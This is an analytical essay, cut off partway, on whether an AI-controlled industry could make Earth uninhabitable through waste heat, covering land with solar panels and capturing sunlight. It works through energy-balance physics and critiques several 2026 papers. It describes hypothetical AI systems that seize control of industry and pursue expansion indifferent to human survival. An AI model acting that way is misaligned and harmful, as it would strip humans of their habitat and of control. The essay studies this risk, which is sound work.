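# How an expanding AI industry could compete with humans for heat capacity, land and sunlight

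## What the argument claims, and the quantities it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including science, engineering and strategy. The argument about industrial growth is that an industry run and extended by AI without human labour could grow until it overheated the planet, covered its surface, or collected the sunlight that now reaches it. Humans would then die as a by-product of construction, roughly as other species die when people drain a marsh to build on it. Unlike some other reasons for fearing a superintelligence, this argument does not depend on weapons or a struggle over who is in charge.

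The usual answer is that a superintelligence would not need the Earth because space is vast. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, gave this answer in a keynote speech. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he expects AIs to realise that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere", since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he concludes that nobody has reason to worry. But he does not quite promise safety. He regards AI that surpasses us as the natural next step for mankind, and he says little about what happens to the biosphere before the AIs have left it.

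Ugo Bardi is more careful in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He grants that humans and AIs will compete for land, because solar panels and farms both need it, and he describes an extreme case in which panels cover the whole planet and no biological life survives. But he expects the competition to be transient. A panel in orbit receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, uninterrupted by night or weather, while the best sites on the ground average around 200, so the AIs would mostly move to orbit and stop competing for the surface. In his scenario, a smaller human population keeps the temperate and polar regions, with few minerals left to mine. The AIs' departure would not help humans, though, if the ground had become uninhabitable by then.

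Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have often met the reassurance that a powerful AI would give up very little by preserving humans. They list it in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, among the questions the book takes up. Their answer on the same website, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, begins with the point that the AI will start out on Earth. It could use the oceans to cool computers and the planet's matter to build probes to other stars. If it declined to use them, it would lose time, and meanwhile distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that it is a mistake to ask whether the biosphere or the Sun holds more energy, because an AI can take both. It gains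 from taking the biosphere's energy whenever that energy exceeds the energy needed to take it.

The reassurance relies on slack, meaning resources so plentiful that humanity's share is negligible. The solar system has enormous slack, but an industry has to start from Earth, where people live, to reach it. The size of the solar system therefore doesn't protect people by itself. To show that an AI would also wreck the Earth while expanding into space, the argument needs several further claims.

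### The argument in five premises

1. An AI, or a group of AIs, gains control of industry.
2. More energy and matter serve its goals.
3. Growth starts on Earth and then turns to the Sun.
4. Growth at full speed makes the Earth unlivable.
5. Nothing in the AI's goals or situation outweighs what it gains by growing at full speed.

If all five hold, humans lose the conditions they need to live, long before the AI can draw on the resources of a galaxy.

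Anyone can check premise 4 with ordinary physics, because the amount of heat the Earth can shed, the land needed to feed people and the light plants need do not depend on what any AI is trying to do.

Premise 3 is partly physical. Growth has to begin on the ground because today's mines, chip factories and launch sites are there. A review on the website Fourmilab tells the familiar story of an AI that maximises paper clips, which starts by taking the Earth apart, then does the same to the other planets and sends probes to the stars. When industry would turn to space depends partly on cost, and some people in the business expect it to happen soon. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, reports that Elon Musk expects AI capacity in orbit to exceed capacity on the ground within five years because computing there will be cheaper. Musk runs the rocket company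 SpaceX, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast. If he is right, the factories that make the satellites would presumably still be on Earth, at least at first. An early move to space would ease the conflicts over heat and land, but not the one over sunlight, because collectors in space can intercept it before it reaches Earth.

Premises 2 and 5 concern motives. The case for premise 2 is that energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, including goals unrelated to industry. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig giant pit mines because they want things that require metal. The premise would fail for an AI that could completely satisfy its goals with a modest power supply and then stopped seeking more.

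Premise 5 matters more than its position at the end of the list suggests. The premise can fail if the AI cares somewhat about humans, if humans are more useful to it alive, or if it fears how another powerful party would respond. It can also fail if the AI gains so little from growing at full speed that even a weak reason would slow it down.

Premise 1 is about power and doesn't depend on the physics of growth. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the philosopher's 2014 book hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, contains a closely similar premise, that a superintelligence would be clever and powerful enough to take over everything useful on Earth, people included. Many people dispute this. The conflicts over heat, land and sunlight arise only if Premise 1 is true, so the rest of the argument assumes it.

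### Indifferent and misaligned AI

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and indifferent if its goals give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. An AI can be misaligned without being indifferent, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A misaligned AI might still care slightly about the people it displaces, or it might dislike them.

The Karlsruhe reconstruction includes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals. If the thesis is right, a system could be highly intelligent and still indifferent to humans. The thesis does not establish how likely such indifference is or what kind of goals training produces.

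Soares's 2023 post covers only the indifferent case. It explains why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy life on Earth. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged that this alone cannot show that AI will probably kill everyone, because one also has to show that the AI would not care. He believes it would not, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky say in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the AI would have to care about us "in precisely the right way". That is a much more contestable claim than anything about pure indifference.

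Premise 5 is not quite true by definition even for an indifferent AI, because the AI's situation might give it a reason to spare humans that its goals do not. One commenter under the post objected that Soares had left out the value of humans for trade and science, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react. Soares's general answer on usefulness is that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange the same matter into something more useful than a human. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the automobile arrived, and notes that the remaining horses are alive largely because some people like horses.

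### Where the idea comes from

Versions of the argument are older than the present AI industry. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas coined the word "ecophagy" to describe self-replicating machines consuming a planet's ecosystems. Yudkowsky and Soares cite his 2000 paper in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, as background to a scene in their book where an AI boils the oceans for coolant. Freitas's machines need no intelligence to consume ecosystems, but in later versions of the argument an intelligent planner directs the machines.

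In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote his best-known line on the subject: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". This describes the indifferent AI's motive exactly, but it has misled some readers about resources. They reasonably object that human bodies contain very little matter and that there are plenty of atoms elsewhere. The worry is stronger when it concerns the surroundings that human bodies need.

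Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shifted the argument to "habitat destruction", which he suggests may cause our demise when an AI begins construction on a global scale. In the passage, as reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, nanotechnology factories would "within days or weeks" tile the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing facilities with cooling towers, and rocket launchers. The panels take up land, the cooling towers are needed because computers give off heat, and the launchers show that the AI would already be leaving Earth while it competed with humans there. *Nick Bostrom*, an archived Wikipedia article, describes the same outcome for an AI given the harmless task of calculating pi, which covers the planet within days because more computers can calculate more digits. The speed is Bostrom's most doubtful assumption, since it depends on a manufacturing technology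 that nobody has, but a slower AI would run into the same conflicts later.

Soares's post gathered these ideas, none of which, he says, is particularly new. He gives three reasons why an indifferent AI would kill us. Living things contain energy that it could use. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, an idealised shell of solar collectors that catches all the light, the biosphere would freeze. And a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. This third reason concerns security and would apply even to an AI that had no use for more energy, so it falls outside the five premises. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the by-products of rapid industrialisation matter much more than the Dyson sphere, and that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for sparing them could be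 enough for an AI to do so. A year later, Yudkowsky returned to the question of sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which answered people who thought the size of the solar system guaranteed that Earth would be spared.

### Three quantities, and growth counted in doublings

The physical premises come down to comparisons between three amounts of power, that is, energy per second, which physicists measure in watts.

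The smallest quantity is the rate at which humanity uses energy now. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the average rate is about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 trillion watts. This figure leaves out the sunlight that grows our food.

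The largest quantity is the Sun's total output. Satellites measure the sunlight that arrives at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and *IAU 2015 Resolution B3 on Recommended Nominal Conversion Constants* (2015), a standard of the International Astronomical Union, gives the result as 1,361 watts per square metre of surface facing the Sun, accurate to within one watt. Because the Sun shines equally in all directions, its total output is this figure multiplied by the area of a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A companion standard, *IAU 2015 Resolution B2 on Recommended Zero Points* (2015), rounds the total to 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts.

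Between them lies the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a flat disc with a radius of about 6,370 kilometres. The area of that disc times 1,361 watts per square metre comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. (Some of this reflects straight back into space.) The Earth's share of the Sun's output follows from geometry alone. With *R* for the Earth's radius and *d* for its distance from the Sun, it is the disc divided by the sphere:

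π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, a figure Yudkowsky and Soares use on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also give it as a percentage, 0.0000045%, which is a hundred times too large.

| Quantity | Power in watts | Multiple of human use in 2025 | Doublings from human use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
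| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 | about 13 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | about 44 |

How much power an AI industry could spare for humans depends on its stage of growth. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. An industry that collected all the Sun's light would have nearly 500 trillion times that. Leaving all of the Earth's sunlight uncollected would reduce its power by one part in 2.2 billion. A solar-powered industry still confined to the Earth's surface would depend on that sunlight for all its power.

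The last column of the table counts growth in doublings, a convenient unit for anything that grows by a steady percentage. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand. Thirteen would raise human energy use from its present level to about that of all the sunlight falling on the Earth. Another 31 would raise it to the whole output of the Sun, even though that output is 2.2 billion times the sunlight falling on the Earth and makes the solar system look inexhaustible.

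How long this growth takes depends on how quickly energy use doubles. According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, world energy use has grown sixfold since the first edition of the *Statistical Review*, which is now in its 75th. That is about 2.6 doublings in roughly 75 years, or one every 29 years. At that pace, human energy use would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 380 years and the Sun's total output in about 1,300. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, each doubling would take 41 years. An industry whose energy use doubled every year would grow by the same factors in 13 and 44 years.

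Repeated doubling also gives little warning that a limit is near, because each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier growth combined. An industry one doubling away from using as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight uses only half that amount, and an industry four doublings away uses about 6%. If its energy use doubled every year, it would go from 6% to the full amount in four years.

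## How waste heat limits industry on Earth

Nearly all the energy that industry uses on Earth turns into heat. A computer chip heats up as soon as current runs through it. A motor produces motion first, but friction and braking turn that motion into heat, and a lamp's light warms whatever absorbs it. The energy that stays in refined metals or leaves Earth with rockets and radio signals is too small to affect the total much. A more efficient machine does more with the same energy, but that energy still becomes heat, so the heat load on the Earth depends on how much power industry draws.

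Machines can pass their heat to the air or to a river, but the Earth is surrounded by a vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating infrared light into space. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfectly black surface emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins (Celsius-sized degrees counted from absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because of the fourth power, a surface that gets 1% hotter emits about 4% more. A planet with a new source of heat therefore warms until it radiates as much power as it absorbs from outside and releases from its own sources. Its temperature then stays steady, a condition physicists call energy balance.

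As early as 1969, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko wrote that, at the growth rate of his day, the heat humans produce would be comparable with the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. The astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam quote him in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2025), the most useful recent treatment of the problem. The paper examines how long any technological species could keep increasing its energy use before it made its own planet uninhabitable.

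### Adding an industry to the energy balance

Their calculation averages everything over the whole surface of the planet and over the year. It needs five quantities:

- S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre facing the Sun.
- A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3 for the Earth.
- Q is the waste heat of industry, in watts per square metre of the planet's surface.
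- T₀ is the average surface temperature without industry, 288 K or about 15 °C.
- τ is the fraction of the surface's infrared radiation that, in effect, gets out to space. The greenhouse effect keeps it below 1.

The Earth catches sunlight on a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times as large, so the average square metre receives S/4 and absorbs S(1 − A)/4. That is about 238 watts. Without industry, the planet radiates exactly this much:

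S(1 − A)/4 = τσT₀⁴

With industry, it has to radiate the waste heat as well, at some higher temperature T:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both τ and σ. Taking the fourth root and subtracting the original temperature then gives the warming:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

Balbi and Lingam divide the world's energy use in 2022 by the Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and get about 0.04 watts per square metre. By the formula, this much waste heat warms the Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases humans have added have a heating effect of 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so present climate policy barely considers waste heat. Its effect is already noticeable in dense cities, however. The table shows what happens as Q grows.

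| Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from present use | Warming by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 K |
| 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 1.2 K |
| 20 | 500 | 9 | 6 K |
| 40 | 1,000 | 10 | 11 K |
| 170 | 4,300 | 12 | 42 K |
| 430 | 11,000 | 13.4 | 85 K, to an average of 100 °C |

Warming is at first almost proportional to the waste heat released, then grows more slowly because a hotter planet loses heat much faster. Raising Earth's average temperature to 100 °C would take about 430 watts of waste heat per square metre, which is more than all the sunlight reaching the planet (about 340). Solar panels on the ground could not supply that much, so an industry would need fusion or energy brought down from space.

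### Why the real warming would be worse

The formula treats τ as a constant, but τ falls as the planet warms, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs infrared light that would otherwise escape. Climate models, which include this feedback, generally find a warming of around 3 K when carbon dioxide doubles, according to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012). Such a doubling heats the planet by a little under 4 watts per square metre, about as much as a hundredfold rise in energy use would. The warming from a hundredfold rise is therefore probably closer to 3 K than to the 1.2 K the formula gives.

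Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations from 2009. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre in the continental United States and western Europe, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 K. Balbi and Lingam call the agreement good, and it is good enough for their purpose. But the simulated warming is up to 50% higher, and they say the formula probably gives an underestimate.

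A worse problem at higher temperatures is the runaway greenhouse. It differs from ordinary water vapour feedback, although Goldblatt and Watson say people commonly mistake it for an extreme form of that feedback. In the ordinary regime, a warmer surface still sends more radiation to space, so the planet finds a new balance. But a hot, wet atmosphere becomes opaque to infrared light at nearly every wavelength. Then only the upper part of the weather layer can radiate to space, and condensing water keeps that part at a nearly fixed temperature. Heating the surface further adds steam below without increasing the radiation from the top. If the planet takes in more heat than the top can radiate, it keeps warming while the oceans evaporate. It finds a new balance only when the surface reaches about 1,400 K or more and is hot enough to radiate at shorter wavelengths.

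Older calculations put the maximum heat the Earth can radiate to space at 310 watts per square metre. Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013) recalculated it in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, using much more detailed data on how water absorbs light, and found 282. The Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre today. That leaves 43 watts per square metre for industry, about a thousand times present energy use.

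That subtraction overstates how much waste heat Earth could shed, because a warmer and wetter Earth also absorbs more sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues calculated emission and absorption together, and their result applies directly to waste heat. As the surface warms from its present temperature, the gap between the heat Earth emits and the sunlight it absorbs first grows and then shrinks. The largest gap is the most heat from other sources that the planet could shed while keeping a temperate climate. With pre-industrial greenhouse gases, this limit is 24 watts per square metre, or some 600 times present energy use. It falls to 18 watts per square metre with the gases expected by 2100 in a very high emissions scenario, and to zero at 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly 70 times the present level. The simple formula gives 7 K of warming at 24 watts per square metre, with no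 sign that the climate has reached a limit.

These numbers are uncertain. They come from a model of a single column of air without clouds, which uses a brighter surface to represent low cloud. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) used a three-dimensional climate model instead. In its simulations, clouds increased the warming, but dry air sinking over the subtropics let extra heat escape, and overall the planet was more stable than the one-dimensional models had suggested. The runaway began when average sunlight rose from 341 to 375 watts per square metre. At today's albedo, the Earth would absorb about 24 of those 34 extra watts, which is again around 600 times present energy use. The two estimates match so closely partly by luck. Neither study simulated industrial heat, which would enter at the surface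 and perhaps in a few regions, whereas sunlight falls mostly on the tropics.

It should make little difference that the heat comes from below. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) studies planets heated from inside as their star's gravity repeatedly deforms them. It adds this internal heat to the starlight when testing whether a planet has crossed the limit, so a planet safely below the limit on starlight alone can still cross it. An industry burning fusion fuel would likewise add heat to the Earth beyond what it gets from sunlight.

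### Where people, crops and oceans fail

Humans cool themselves by evaporating sweat. In air that is hot and humid enough, sweat stops evaporating, and even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats within hours. Balbi and Lingam cite a 2010 estimate that 12 K of global warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans, and a 2021 study that finds heat stress across many species above 10 K. By the simple formula, a roughly thousandfold rise in energy use would cause either level of warming. With feedbacks, a rise several times smaller would be enough. At 12 K most of humanity would lose its home, but some people could presumably still live near the poles, on high ground or in cooled buildings, so humans might not go extinct.

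The lowest threshold, about 6 K of warming, comes from simulations in which species depend on one another, so each extinction causes more. In these simulations, rapid warming of that size was enough to collapse biodiversity globally. It is hard to say whether this would happen quite like this in reality, since nobody can test such models on a whole biosphere.

Balbi and Lingam give no figure for crops, and a single number would be misleading because harvests shrink gradually and fail in the hottest regions first. Wheat, rice and maize set less grain if a heatwave strikes while they flower. Given time, farmers can move crops towards the poles or breed hardier ones. Famine would very likely come well before warming reached 12 K, particularly if the warming took years instead of centuries.

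Heat or hunger would kill everyone while the oceans were still full. At about 330 K (57 °C, or 42 K of warming), the upper atmosphere may become moist enough for sunlight to split the water there and for its hydrogen to escape to space. This state, called a moist greenhouse, is Balbi and Lingam's upper threshold for habitability. It would remove the oceans extremely slowly. According to Goldblatt and Watson, even the much faster escape after a full runaway would take a few hundred million years to remove an ocean. Leconte and colleagues found that the upper atmosphere stayed too cold and dry for moist-greenhouse water loss to begin.

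Machines tolerate more heat than people do. Computer chips commonly run at 80 °C, and although hotter surroundings make them harder to cool, enough warming to kill people would not be enough to stop industry. An AI indifferent to people would therefore have no reason of its own to limit warming to 12 K.

### Which sources of energy add heat

Coal, oil, gas, uranium and fusion fuel all hold energy that would have stayed where it was if nobody had released it. Using them adds new heat to the planet, watt for watt. Solar panels collect energy that was mostly going to warm the Earth in any case, and they add heat only by being darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam write the added heat as

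Q = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where P is the power collected and Aₛ is the albedo of the panels. Perfectly black panels (Aₛ = 0) would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collect. If they covered the whole planet, they would add about 102 watts per square metre and, by the simple formula, warm it by 27 K. That is four times the heat at which the models above lose their temperate climate. So solar power on the ground relaxes the heat limit without removing it, even before one asks where the land would come from.

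The formula makes solar power look better than it is by counting all the light a panel absorbs as useful power, when ordinary panels turn only about a fifth of it into electricity. A panel that reflects 5% of the light, on a site that used to reflect 30%, adds more heat than it delivers in electricity. But the formula also makes solar power look worse than it is, because it uses the whole planet's albedo of 0.3, much of which comes from clouds that a solar farm doesn't change. The surface alone reflects about 12%, according to Goldblatt and colleagues, and seawater about half of that. Panels would therefore add almost no heat if they floated on dark water, but a good deal on bright desert sand.

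Energy collected in orbit and beamed to the ground adds new heat to Earth, as fusion does. If the machines that use the energy stay in orbit, their heat goes straight into space.

An industry could also offset its heat by blocking some sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson describe a proposal for millions of small sunshades between the Earth and the Sun, which would block 1.8% of the light. They estimate the effect at about 6 watts per square metre, enough to offset the heat from about 150 times present energy use. Offsetting a thousandfold rise would mean blocking about a sixth of the sunlight, which would leave crops with a sixth less light. If all sunlight were blocked, the Earth could shed 239 watts per square metre of industrial heat at its present temperature, or about 6,000 times present use, but nothing would grow. If an AI were to keep people alive, sunshades would allow its industry only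 a few more doublings.

### Why the date depends so little on the details

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a species whose energy use grows by about 1% a year loses habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. They count from the start of the growth, which for humanity they place around 1800. If P₀ is the power used at the start, P the power used at the threshold and *a* the yearly growth rate, the time is

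t ≈ (1/a) × ln(P/P₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes the answer sturdy. Suppose the dangerous level of heat is ten times higher than they think, or machines somehow give off only a tenth of the heat. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, at 1% growth this adds 230 years to a span of nearly a thousand. A mistake about the growth rate does far more damage, because the time is inversely proportional to it. At 2% growth the whole span halves.

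The figure holds for their 6 K threshold, which energy use growing 1% a year from its 1800 level would reach after about 960 years. The moist greenhouse would take closer to 1,200 years. Starting from today's energy use, warming would reach 6 K in about 620 years at 1% growth and 310 years at 2%. An industry that started at that same level and doubled its energy use every year would reach 6 K in nine years. An older estimate that they cite, 10 K within 350 years on present trends, is roughly consistent with these times.

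The formula gives the temperature at which the planet eventually settles, but the ocean takes time to warm, which matters when industry grows this fast. The delay isn't long, since 40 watts per square metre would warm the top hundred metres of the ocean by about 4 °C in a year if none of the heat escaped. Temperatures would still trail a fast-growing industry by some years, and by the time people felt 6 K of warming, the machines could already be giving off enough heat to cause several times that much.

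*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, finds it very unlikely that physical limits would block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. The limits it lists include the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which are indeed remote, but the limit on the heat that people can survive is only nine or ten doublings away. This is compatible with the review's finding, because an economy can grow without using proportionally more energy, and heat that kills people does not necessarily block growth if machines do the work.

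### What "boiling the oceans" would mean

In writing about AI, "boiling the oceans" has become shorthand for the problem of industrial waste heat. Freitas had already treated the heat from self-replicating machines as a danger. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the sea as coolant, but this would not remove any heat from the Earth. Evaporating water carries heat into the atmosphere, and the Earth still has to radiate it into space.

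On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, a reader asked whether the phrase referred to a specific physical model or just meant a very big change. Nobody in the exchange could point to a standard reference. One reply calculated that, ignoring the greenhouse effect, a thousandfold rise in energy use would warm the Earth by about 10 K, which would wreck the biosphere but leave the sea liquid. Another estimated that if each of ten billion people had 16 kilograms of active nanomachines, running at 10 kilowatts per kilogram, the waste heat would be enough to melt the polar ice caps, and that boiling the oceans would take perhaps a hundred times more. Those machines would give off about 3 watts per square metre, some 80 times present energy use, which might well melt the ice caps eventually, though slowly. A hundred times as much would be about 300 watts per square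 metre, which by the formula would bring the average temperature to about 80 °C, so the reply's estimate for boiling the oceans was not far off.

Another participant argued that fusing the Earth's hydrogen would release more than enough energy to boil the oceans, but expected it not to happen, partly because it would save an AI very little time. *Could waste heat become an environment problem in the future (centuries)?*, a question another reader posted on the same forum, assumed cheap fusion power and an economy that always needs more energy. Those two assumptions are enough to make waste heat a problem even without AI.

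Literally boiling the oceans would take much more heat than killing everyone. Goldblatt and Watson explain that some liquid ocean would remain until the surface reached 647 K (374 °C), because the steam adds to the weight of the atmosphere and the higher pressure raises the boiling point. Heating and evaporating all the seawater takes roughly 3 × 10²⁷ joules. An industry with ten thousand times our energy use would make the surface unlivable within a few years, but it would need around 500 years to boil away the oceans, even after the radiation limit had stopped most of the extra heat from escaping.

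Fusion fuel is the only fuel on Earth with enough energy to boil the oceans. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) tabulates the energy in the Earth's coal, oil, gas and uranium, which together hold about one five-thousandth of the heat needed. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater that fusion reactors could burn, holds about five thousand times the heat needed.

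An industry might not have to supply all the heat needed to evaporate the oceans. For a steam atmosphere without clouds, Goldblatt and colleagues found that the Earth would absorb 294 watts per square metre of sunlight but could emit only 282. If that is right, once an industry had pushed the planet past the limit, the Sun would go on evaporating the oceans for thousands of years even if the industry switched off all its machines. Clouds could change the result in either direction. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) followed the process in a three-dimensional model, from the evaporation of the ocean to a dry phase after it. The clouds changed greatly during the evaporation and tended to strengthen the greenhouse effect, but the tipping point depended on how the simulation was set up.

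### The 2026 papers on the heat of AI

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to the present AI industry and arrive at alarmingly short times. Nachtrieb and Smith define a "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat has brought the Earth's surface to 100 °C, and calculate that growth of 15% a year would reach it in 67 years. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper treats collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step.)

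The arithmetic behind the 67-year estimate is sound, but two of its inputs are questionable. The paper starts from about 255 K, the temperature of an Earth without any greenhouse effect. Starting from the real 288 K shortens the time only to 62 years, because the time depends on the logarithm of the energy use required. The growth rate matters more. The paper applies 15% a year, the growth rate of AI's electricity use, to the energy use of the whole world, which grew by 1.7% in 2025. According to the paper, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a sixth of the energy total in the calculation. AI's own energy use therefore starts some 400 times lower and would need another 40 years at 15% a year to make up the difference. A century would be a fairer estimate than 67 years, if 15% growth could last that long.

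*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, rightly makes the opposite complaint, that 67 years is an upper bound because the Earth becomes uninhabitable long before 100 °C. At 15% growth, energy use would have risen a thousandfold about 16 years before the Kelvin Limit. The paper's simulation leaves out heat, and its industry runs on fusion until the deuterium is gone in 2200, many decades after the surface would have passed 100 °C.

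William Zhu and Lei Zhu argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) that waste heat is the main physical limit on AI. They correctly distinguish fossil and nuclear energy, which add new heat, from solar and wind energy, which redirect heat that is already there. However, they overlook that dark solar panels can absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover. The paper doesn't quantify the limit, but its sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), predicts that accumulating heat will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years.

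They set the threshold at 1.5 °C of global warming, of which 0.3 °C remains. Warming the Earth's surface and upper ocean by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining margin is 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At this rate, it would reach the threshold in 6.5 years.

That surplus is the Earth's energy imbalance, not waste heat. It is the gap between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the infrared light it emits, and it is caused by greenhouse gases and cleaner air. Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat", and their main equation treats it as the sum of the heat from human activity and the heat from AI, less whatever AI saves by making the economy more efficient. That equation implies that humanity could end the imbalance by using less energy of any kind. But all human energy use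 gives off only about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is 3% of the imbalance, and the electricity for AI gives off less than 0.01% of it. The paper partly acknowledges this by saying that carbon emissions remain the primary driver and that the heat of AI is currently minor.

The 6.5-year figure is therefore the time ordinary global warming would take to reach a target that governments have agreed on. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) repeats the figure without the concession, and describes the whole 2.19 × 10²² joules a year as waste heat. If all the heat from the world's present energy use stayed on Earth and nothing else changed, it would take about 220 years to use up the same margin. The heat from AI at its 2024 level would take nearly 90,000 years.

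## Competition for land, living matter and the Earth itself

An industry that gave off little waste heat could still leave people without food, because its machines could take up land needed for crops. Industry could take the Earth's surface from humans by covering it, by consuming what lives on it, or by digging the planet away. Covering land could begin to hurt people after energy use doubles a few times, but digging away the whole planet would take an industry that uses about as much energy as the Sun puts out.

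### Covering the ground with solar panels

Averaged over day and night and over the whole globe, about 185 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the surface. A panel that turns 20% of it into electricity delivers 37 watts. Humans use about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, so a hundred times as much would take

(100 × 1.9 × 10¹³) / 37 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹³ square metres

of panels. That is 51 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the world's cropland and pasture together.

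| Multiple of present energy use | Panels (million km²) | Share of the Earth's surface | Share of its land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 51 | 10% | 34% |
| 290 | 149 | 29% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 510 | 100% | 340% |

The solar panels needed to meet present energy use would fit into a country the size of Spain, so solar power seems to need little land today. If energy use rose a thousandfold, panels would have to cover the Earth's entire surface, including the oceans, with no gaps between them. More efficient panels would help only a little. Doubling their efficiency would allow energy use to double just once more, and even a perfect panel could deliver only five times as much energy as the panels assumed here.

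An efficient industry could do more with the same land. According to the Energy Institute's review, the world wastes two-thirds of its energy supply as heat, much of it in engines and power stations that burn fuel. An all-electric industry might therefore do a hundred times today's useful work with panels on about 11% of the land. That would postpone the conflict by another one or two doublings.

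Solar power is also growing much faster than energy use as a whole. It grew by 30% in 2025 and reached 8.7% of the world's electricity. If it kept growing at that rate, it would supply a hundred times today's total energy use in about 34 years. Today's solar industry would almost certainly slow down long before then because its human customers have no use for so much power, but an industry that builds for itself would not be limited by human demand.

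Panels would presumably go to deserts first. Covering the Sahara, which is about 9 million square kilometres, could supply roughly 20 times present energy use. A little over two doublings of that area would cover a third of all land, and less than two more would cover the rest. If the industry doubles every year, building in deserts first would therefore spare farmland for only a few years.

The sea offers more room, and panels on 14% of it could supply the same hundredfold rise without using any farmland, although storms and salt water would make them more expensive to build and maintain. Covering much more of the sea would harm life. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, note that the oceans contribute about as much as the land to the yearly growth of plants and other organisms that live on sunlight. But people get most of their food from the land, so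 an industry willing to pay for floating panels could leave them enough to eat for longer. At a hundredfold rise, an AI that gave some weight to humans could therefore avoid the conflict over land by accepting the higher cost of building at sea.

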